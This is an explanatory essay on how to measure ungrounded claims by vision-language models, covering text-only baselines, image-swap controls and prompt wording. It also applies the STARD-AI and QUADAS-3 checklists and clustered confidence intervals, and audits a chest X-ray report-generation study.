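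The benchmarks are part of the problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the benchmark ReXVQA, without the images. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its score came entirely from general knowledge and patterns in the questions and answer options.

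Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, this left 23% to 26% of the questions. But the filter also removes questions that models get right by luck. With five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. It also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtered scores are therefore useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge.

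### Swapping the images

Another test is to give the model the wrong image. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks with the correct image, a blank gray one and a randomly chosen one from the same benchmark. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, one on text questions and one on questions with images. The published rates for the original model imply these counts:

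| | Right with swapped image | Wrong with swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with correct image** | 119 | 107 |
| **Wrong with correct image** | 56 | 118 |

Only the 163 questions in which one answer was right and the other wrong show any effect on accuracy. If the correct image made no difference, they should split about evenly, but they split 107 to 56. This is good evidence that the model made some use of the images. Zafar and colleagues derive several measures from such comparisons:

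| Measure | Definition | Original model | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit rate | Right with the correct image, wrong with the swapped one | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Harm rate | Wrong with the correct image, right with the swapped one | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Visual reliance score | Benefit rate minus harm rate | 12.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Blank drop | Accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with a blank one | 13.0 points | 12.5 points |
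| Image sensitivity | Share of answers that change after the swap | 48.2% | 39.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the model changed its answer less often when the image changed. Zafar and colleagues interpret an image sensitivity below 50% as a sign that answers don't depend on the image. That threshold is too strict for yes-or-no questions. If the right answer is "yes" for half the images, a random replacement has the same right answer about half the time, so a perfect model would change only about half its answers.

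The samples are also small. On the pathology benchmark PathVQA, the version trained on text was right 56% of the time with the correct images and 65% with swapped ones. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the correct images to 5 points better, so this isn't good evidence that the correct images made the model less accurate.

Zafar and colleagues also counted what they call hallucinated visual reasoning, meaning responses in which the model's reasoning described something visual but its answer stayed the same after the swap. These made up 38% to 43% of all responses, or 53% to 61% of the responses with a visual claim. The percentages aren't fabrication rates, because a description can be true even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

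### Question format and tone

The wording of a question can change the measured error rate even when the image stays the same. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li found that the five models that write text had error rates 18 to 75 percentage points lower on yes-or-no questions than on open descriptions, with an average gap of 55 points. Part of the gap probably arises because an open description can be wrong about any of 12 findings, while a yes-or-no answer can be wrong about only one.

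The results for the sixth model, BiomedCLIP, suggest that this part is large. The prompt doesn't affect how BiomedCLIP matches X-rays to findings, so a question can't make it analyze the image more thoroughly. Its error rate still fell from 79.1% on open descriptions to 27.6% on yes-or-no questions.

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied how forcefully a prompt demanded an answer. They generated 600 images that lacked the detail the prompt asked about, such as a badge with an illegible name, and tested three small open models with five prompts per image. The mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible. The next asked the model to "attempt to transcribe" the name, and the strongest ordered the model to provide it without refusing.

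Fabrication rose sharply between the first two prompts in all three models. It didn't keep rising steadily as the prompts became more forceful, and fell at the third level for Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger refusals. The initial rise isn't clearly an effect of tone, because the first prompt asks whether something is legible, which a model can answer with "no" without producing a name, while the second asks what it says.

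Even a prompt that seems to encourage caution can backfire. Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, again without attaching an image. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time, perhaps because the instruction implied there was an image.

### Control conditions

Researchers can add three kinds of control to a study, each of which gives a different two-by-two table:

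| Control | Two-by-two comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Image attached or missing, against model describes it or declines | Whether the model notices that the image is missing |
| Wrong image | Right or wrong with the correct image, against right or wrong with another | Whether accuracy depends on having the correct image |
| Altered region | Finding visible or edited out, against finding reported or not | Whether a particular claim depends on that part of the image |

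The mirage rate uses only the cases with a missing image. A model that refused every request would have a mirage rate of zero, so a study also needs to report how often the model answers when the image is present. *Tone Matters* has the same limitation because every image lacks the requested detail. Adding matching images with legible badges would show whether a model that refuses to guess can still read a name.

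To test fairly whether a model uses the image, a replacement image should change the right answer to the question. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with similar ones that had a different labeled answer. The swaps lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. But each replacement's label may answer a different question from the one asked, and some training images they paired by the same method were practically identical. The original answer may therefore still have been right after some swaps.

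Altering the region of an image that a claim describes gives the most direct evidence of whether that claim depends on the image. Suppose a model reports a nodule in 80 of 100 X-rays that show one. Researchers then edit out the nodules and keep the prompts the same, and the model still reports a nodule in 70 of the X-rays. Sensitivity is 80%, but specificity on the edited images is 30%, so J is 0.10. Most of the 80 correct reports evidently didn't depend on the visible nodule.

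One objection to these controls, especially the first, is that a missing image is an unnatural input. Developers train models to answer questions about images they receive, so we may learn little about normal use from how models behave without one. The evidence partly supports this objection. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on three benchmarks, so its score without images depended on the instructions as well as on the clues in the text.

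A large drop in accuracy can also reflect refusals. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, largely because it refused to answer, while the accuracy of three other models fell by 2.4 to 8.5 points. Refusing was appropriate, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o relied on the images more than the other models did when the images were available.

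The choice of control can also greatly change the apparent difference between two models. The later paper by Zafar and colleagues gives these accuracies for the original Qwen model and the version trained with images:

| Model | Correct image | No image | Blank image | Shuffled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 34.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

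The original model loses 22 points when the image is removed and the trained version loses only four, which suggests that the original relies on images far more. But with blank images, the losses are almost equal, at 13.0 and 12.5 points. The last column needs some caution because the later paper describes these images as cut into patches and rearranged, while the earlier one gives matching results for images swapped between questions.

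Images sometimes go missing in practice, when an upload fails or software drops an attachment. The no-image control is therefore a realistic test of whether a model detects that an image is missing, but a poor measure of how much the model uses an image it receives. Wrong images and altered regions measure this better, though they can be unnatural too. A chest X-ray attached to a question about the liver is an obvious mismatch, and editing can leave visible traces. Researchers can check for the effect of editing by altering an irrelevant part of the same image in the same way. If the model also stops reporting a nodule after that edit, it may be responding to the editing rather than to the nodule's removal.

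## What should a study of ungrounded claims report?

STARD 2015 lists 30 items that a diagnostic accuracy study should report, and *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40. The table rewrites the most relevant items as instructions for a hallucination study. The middle column gives the item numbers in STARD 2015 and then in STARD-AI.

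| Topic | Items | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3 / 3 | Who will use the model, on which images and for what purpose |
| Image selection | 6–9 / 7–10, 28 | Source and dates of the images, rules for including them, whether they are consecutive, random or hand-picked, and how well they match the intended use |
| Model | 10a / 15a | Exact version, date of access, full prompt, settings such as temperature, and any limit on output length |
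| Other inputs | 13a / 17a | Any history, answer options or other text that the model received with the image |
| Thresholds | 12a, 12b / 15c, 16c | The rule for counting a claim or label as positive, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing results |
| Reference standard | 10b, 11 / 12, 16a, 16b | Who labeled the images, their expertise, what they looked at, and the reason for choosing this method |
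| Blinding | 13b / 17b | Whether the people who set the reference saw the model's output |
| Flow diagram | 19 / 24 | The path from all eligible images to the scored outputs, with a reason for each loss |
| Two-by-two table | 23 / 30 | Counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives |
| Indeterminate and missing outputs | 15, 16 / 19, 20 | The number of hedged answers, refusals and failed outputs, and the scoring rule for each |
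| Precision of the estimates | 18, 24 / 22, 31 | The planned number of images, the reason for it, and an interval around each rate |

Under both checklists, a study should describe the index test in enough detail to replicate it. For a language model, that means the exact version and the wording of the prompt, although neither checklist mentions prompts or temperature. A detector study should give the same detail for its automated judge. A hallucination study should also report the unit of counting and the length of the output, since each can greatly change the rate. The checklists omit both because a blood test normally gives one result per patient.

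Fixing thresholds in advance, as RadFlag's developers did, prevents researchers from trying several and reporting the one that looks best. Researchers should also fix their prompts in advance. Asgari and colleagues instead refined theirs on their test transcripts.

A flow diagram shows how many cases are missing from the final rate. Suppose a study starts with 1,000 photographs. The annotators can't agree on 60, the model refuses to describe 90, and software errors cut off another 10 descriptions. If 84 of the remaining 840 descriptions contain a fabrication, the rate is 10%, but a reader who sees only that rate can't tell that 16% of the photographs dropped out.

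Under STARD-AI, researchers should also report whether they have stored the model's outputs and made them available for checking. Keeping the outputs matters more for language models than for most medical tests, because a developer may withdraw a model soon after the study is published. Other researchers can then still apply corrected labels or a different scoring rule to the stored outputs.

### QUADAS-3

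QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, has six phases, according to the University of Bristol. Reviewers first state their review question and define an "ideal test accuracy trial" for it. For each study, they then draw a flow diagram and choose which accuracy estimates to assess. Finally, they judge each estimate's risk of bias and its applicability to the review question, and give an overall judgment.

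The ideal trial gives reviewers a specific design to compare a real study with. To measure how often a model fabricates objects for blind users, the ideal trial might use 2,000 consecutive photographs that those users submitted to an app. The model would describe them using the app's own prompt, and two people who hadn't seen its descriptions would label every photograph. POPE differs from this trial in its photographs, questions and labels. These differences don't make POPE a bad benchmark, but they limit what the app's developer can learn from its scores.

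QUADAS-3 has four domains for risk of bias. The examples show what each could cover in a hallucination study.

| Domain | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|
| Participants | The researchers chose images on which earlier models had failed |
| Index test | They chose the prompt or threshold after seeing the test results |
| Target condition | The labels were wrong, or the labelers had read the model's output |
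| Analysis | The calculation left out refusals or disputed images |

Reviewers also judge applicability in the first three domains. Whiting and colleagues explain that the analysis domain replaced the "flow and timing" domain in the previous version, QUADAS-2.

Judging each estimate separately suits hallucination studies because they often report several measures of different quality. The severity comparison in *HalluCXR* used a different method for one of the six models, so a reviewer could rate it at higher risk of bias than the paper's keyword-based error rates. Under QUADAS-2, the reviewer would have given the whole study a single rating in each domain.

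*Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, an early application of QUADAS-3, rated an estimate as high risk overall if any one domain was high risk. Many hallucination estimates would be rated high risk under that rule, so the ratings for individual domains would better show how the estimates differ.

Older reviews of medical AI suggest that problems are most likely in patient selection. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 reviews published up to 2020, of which 27 had used QUADAS-2. In those 27, reviewers had rated 57.5% of 423 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, compared with 26% to 37% in the other domains. "Unclear" often means that a study left out the necessary details, so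 these figures reflect poor reporting as well as poor design.

### Intervals for correlated claims

Because claims about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, a thousand claims about 100 photographs contain less information than a thousand claims about different photographs. If each image contributes $m$ claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims about the same image, then $n$ claims are worth about

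$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten claims per image and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 claims are worth about 357, and the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one that ignores the correlation.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on text benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

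A cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* used one for dental scans that each contributed between one and eight teeth. The researchers drew scans at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the teeth from each scan they drew. They recalculated the accuracy for each of 2,000 such samples and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. A hallucination study can resample images the same way, keeping every claim about each image. If some patients have several images, it should resample patients instead.

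The adjustment sometimes changes the interval very little. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* reports that one language model detected 83.1% of 438 findings on dental X-rays, with a patient-level bootstrap interval of 79.5% to 86.5%. Treating the findings as independent gives almost the same interval. But researchers can't know this without doing the calculation, which requires knowing which images came from the same patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* reports unadjusted intervals because the dataset didn't link images to patients.

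Resampling also needs enough groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few clusters. If the images come from only four hospitals, resampling the hospitals gives a poor estimate of how results would vary at other hospitals, however many images each supplied.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of prompt or judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that ordinary intervals substantially understate uncertainty because they leave out disagreement between judges and sensitivity to the prompt. Using several judges reduced the variance more than any other single change, but averaging can't remove errors that the judges share.

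*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the same judge's verdicts varied between runs even with a fixed version and a temperature of zero, settings that researchers often assume make verdicts repeatable. The variation was large enough to change the result on close items. For overall leaderboard scores, the limited sample of prompts caused more uncertainty than the repeated runs. A study should therefore rerun the judge on at least some outputs, but a larger or more varied test set will often do more to make the overall rate precise.

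### Comparing models on the same images

When two models describe the same images, both tend to do worse on the hard ones. A paired comparison removes this shared variation. Suppose two models each describe 400 photographs:

| | Model B fabricates | Model B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A fabricates** | 40 | 40 |
| **Model A does not** | 20 | 300 |

Model A fabricates in 20% of its descriptions and Model B in 15%. Because both models described the same photographs, the results can be paired, and the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. This is reasonable evidence that Model B fabricates less often on images of this kind. If the results came from different photographs, the interval would run from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so chance could explain the difference.

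Miller gives the general formula for the standard error of the difference:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on each image, and their correlation in the example is 0.49. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from two separate error rates, so a study should publish either the correlation or a table like the one above. If the images come in groups, a bootstrap can resample whole groups and recalculate the difference between the models each time.

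### How many normal images?

Many medical test sets contain few normal images, which makes it hard to estimate how often a model fabricates findings on them. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five report-writing models on X-rays from 478 emergency patients, only 78 of whom had a normal CT scan. If a model wrote reports free of false findings for 90% of those 78 patients, the 95% margin of error would be 6.7 percentage points, so its false positive rate on normal cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%.

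To reduce the margin to three points, the study would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

normal cases. At the same share of normal scans, that means about 2,360 patients. A cheaper option is to include extra normal cases at a known rate and weight the results, as described earlier.

The calculation assumes one image per patient. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need about 730 normal images. Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites evidence that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate it well, so trying several values is sensible.

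Specificity for a single finding is easier to estimate, because a patient with pneumonia can still be a negative case for a collapsed lung. Lim and colleagues, for example, had 276 patients without a pleural effusion. Sensitivity to rare findings can be estimated much less precisely from the same patients. One model, AIRead, detected seven of the nine collapsed lungs, which gives a 95% interval of 40% to 97% for its sensitivity.

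### An audit of the emergency department study

Lim and colleagues included adults with fever or respiratory symptoms who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, between January 2022 and April 2025. Five models (AIRead, Lingshu, MAIRA-2, MedGemma and MedVersa) each wrote a report from the X-ray alone. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the hospital's original report in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. Separately, the researchers used the CT scans to check 15 findings in every report.

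The researchers defined a hallucination as information that could not come from a single frontal X-ray, such as the patient's history, a lateral view, a comparison with an earlier image or an unsupported measurement. This is much narrower than the usual meaning. They classed it as a false positive when MedVersa reported a collapsed lung that wasn't there, but as a hallucination when Lingshu compared the same X-ray with an earlier one it hadn't received. Both are ungrounded claims, and the false collapsed lung is a fabrication.

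The last column of the table adds up the published false positives for all 15 findings.

| Reports by | Hallucination rate | Lung opacity: sensitivity / specificity | Pleural effusion: sensitivity / specificity | False positive findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 0.1% | 60.7% / 85.1% | 43.1% / 97.5% | 73 |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 77.8% / 70.6% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 265 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 16.3% / 89.1% | 21.3% / 90.2% | 319 |
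| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 51.4% / 82.8% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 159 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 76.7% / 47.5% | 71.8% / 75.0% | 422 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 39.3% / 86.9% | 48.0% / 97.1% | 148 |

AIRead had almost no hallucinations by this definition, but it made 265 false positive findings, compared with 159 for MAIRA-2. A reader who took 0.3% and 17.4% as fabrication rates would wrongly conclude that AIRead fabricated less. AIRead also detected 494 of the 889 findings that were present, compared with 297 for MAIRA-2, so its higher false positive count doesn't make it a worse model.

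Some of the 265 may not be fabrications in the sense used here, because the reference was the CT scan and not the X-ray. In 89 of them, the claim was an enlarged heart. About half of the X-rays were taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is, so the X-ray may have supported some of these claims even though the CT scan did not. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivities may be too low, because some findings on CT are hard to see on an X-ray. A program also extracted the findings from the reports, which could have added errors.

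A study should also state whether its hallucination rate is a share of ratings or of reports. MAIRA-2's 17.4% is 248 flags out of 1,425 ratings, since three radiologists each rated the 475 reports in this analysis. The flags could have come from as few as 83 reports or as many as 248, so the share of reports that at least one radiologist flagged is between 17% and 52%. AIRead had four flags, so its share is below 1% either way.

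The comparison with radiologists is less informative than it looks. Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports compared their images with earlier ones, and left three more out of the hallucination analysis because their original reports contained measurements. Such comparisons and measurements count as hallucinations when a model produces them. The exclusions were reasonable, since the hospital's radiologists may have had earlier images and measuring tools, but they practically guaranteed the radiologists a hallucination rate near zero.

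The study does well on many items in the checklist above. It gives the setting, dates and eligibility criteria, includes a flow diagram, and states that the models received no clinical information. It lists the 15 CT findings, with measurable criteria for some of them, and gives the counts and intervals for every sensitivity and specificity. The statistical model for the ratings accounts for repeated ratings of the same patient and by the same radiologist, so the comparisons are effectively paired.

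The paper covers other items only partly. The main text names the models but gives no version numbers, and it leaves the prompts and other details to a supplement. It doesn't explain the sample size or state whether the patients were consecutive or whether the researchers chose their cutoffs in advance. It also doesn't state whether the radiologists who read the CT scans knew what was in the reports, or how hedged statements were counted. The treatment of hedged statements matters most for MedGemma, which often listed several possible explanations for one abnormality. STARD-AI also includes an item on commercial interests, and the authors' affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead.

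A QUADAS-3 reviewer could reach different judgments about different estimates in this study. Comparing the models' hallucination rates with the radiologists' raises a concern about participants, because the exclusions depended on what the radiologists had written. Comparing the models with one another avoids that problem. The sensitivities to CT findings help a hospital that wants to know which diseases a model will miss, but they are less applicable to whether the model's claims match the X-ray.

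### The limits of checklists

Checklists improve reporting, but slowly and unevenly. The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved*, compared 39 diagnostic accuracy studies that the journal published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of reported STARD items rose from 18 to 19.5 out of 29.

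| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Type of sample (consecutive, random or convenience) | 56% | 93% |
| Blinding of those who set the reference | 26% | 37% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% |
| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% |
| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |

The large gains were in items that an editor can check at a glance, but the two-by-two table remained rare even though it is just as easy to check. The study had no comparison journal, so the requirement may not explain all of the improvement. The requirement also didn't ensure that authors followed it. In emergency ultrasound research, *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that studies reported an average of 19.7 of 30 items, and that only five of 74 cited STARD in their methods.

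Studies of language models often omit basic details. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version and 41.1% the full prompt, so many published error rates can't be tied to a particular model and prompt. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after July 2024, when researchers published a reporting guideline for language models. Many of the later papers were probably written before the guideline appeared, so the drop isn't good evidence that it failed.

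A study can also follow a checklist and still rely on an uninformative measure. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* tested whether language models could find errors in radiology reports, and it followed the STARD-AI checklist. The researchers chose Qwen3 as the best model because it was 96% accurate on a sample of 10,000 reports. But 95.4% of the reports in the full dataset contained no error, so a model that never flagged an error would have scored about as well if the sample was similar. Bossuyt and colleagues accept that a checklist is not enough and also call for writing aids, training and tools for reviewers.

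Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* that STARD-AI's length could discourage researchers and that the guideline will need regular updates as AI changes. They still gave it high scores for its development and clarity, but those scores don't measure whether studies improve when researchers use it.

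Researchers wrote these rules for tests on patients, so studies outside medicine should adapt them. Items about adverse events or treatment between two tests, for example, mean little for a set of photographs. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical language models, shows how to adapt the rules. It treats an automated judge as the index test, and a second judge together with blinded clinicians as the reference standard. Its checklist marks items that don't apply and gives the reason for each. The same approach would work for POPE or CHAIR, with images in place of patients.

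No hallucination benchmark outside medicine is known to have adopted STARD, STARD-AI or QUADAS, though some may have. Benchmark developers could get much of the benefit with little extra work by publishing the counts, prompts and model versions they already have alongside the scores. Blinded labeling and a representative sample of images take more work, and researchers have to plan them before the study begins.
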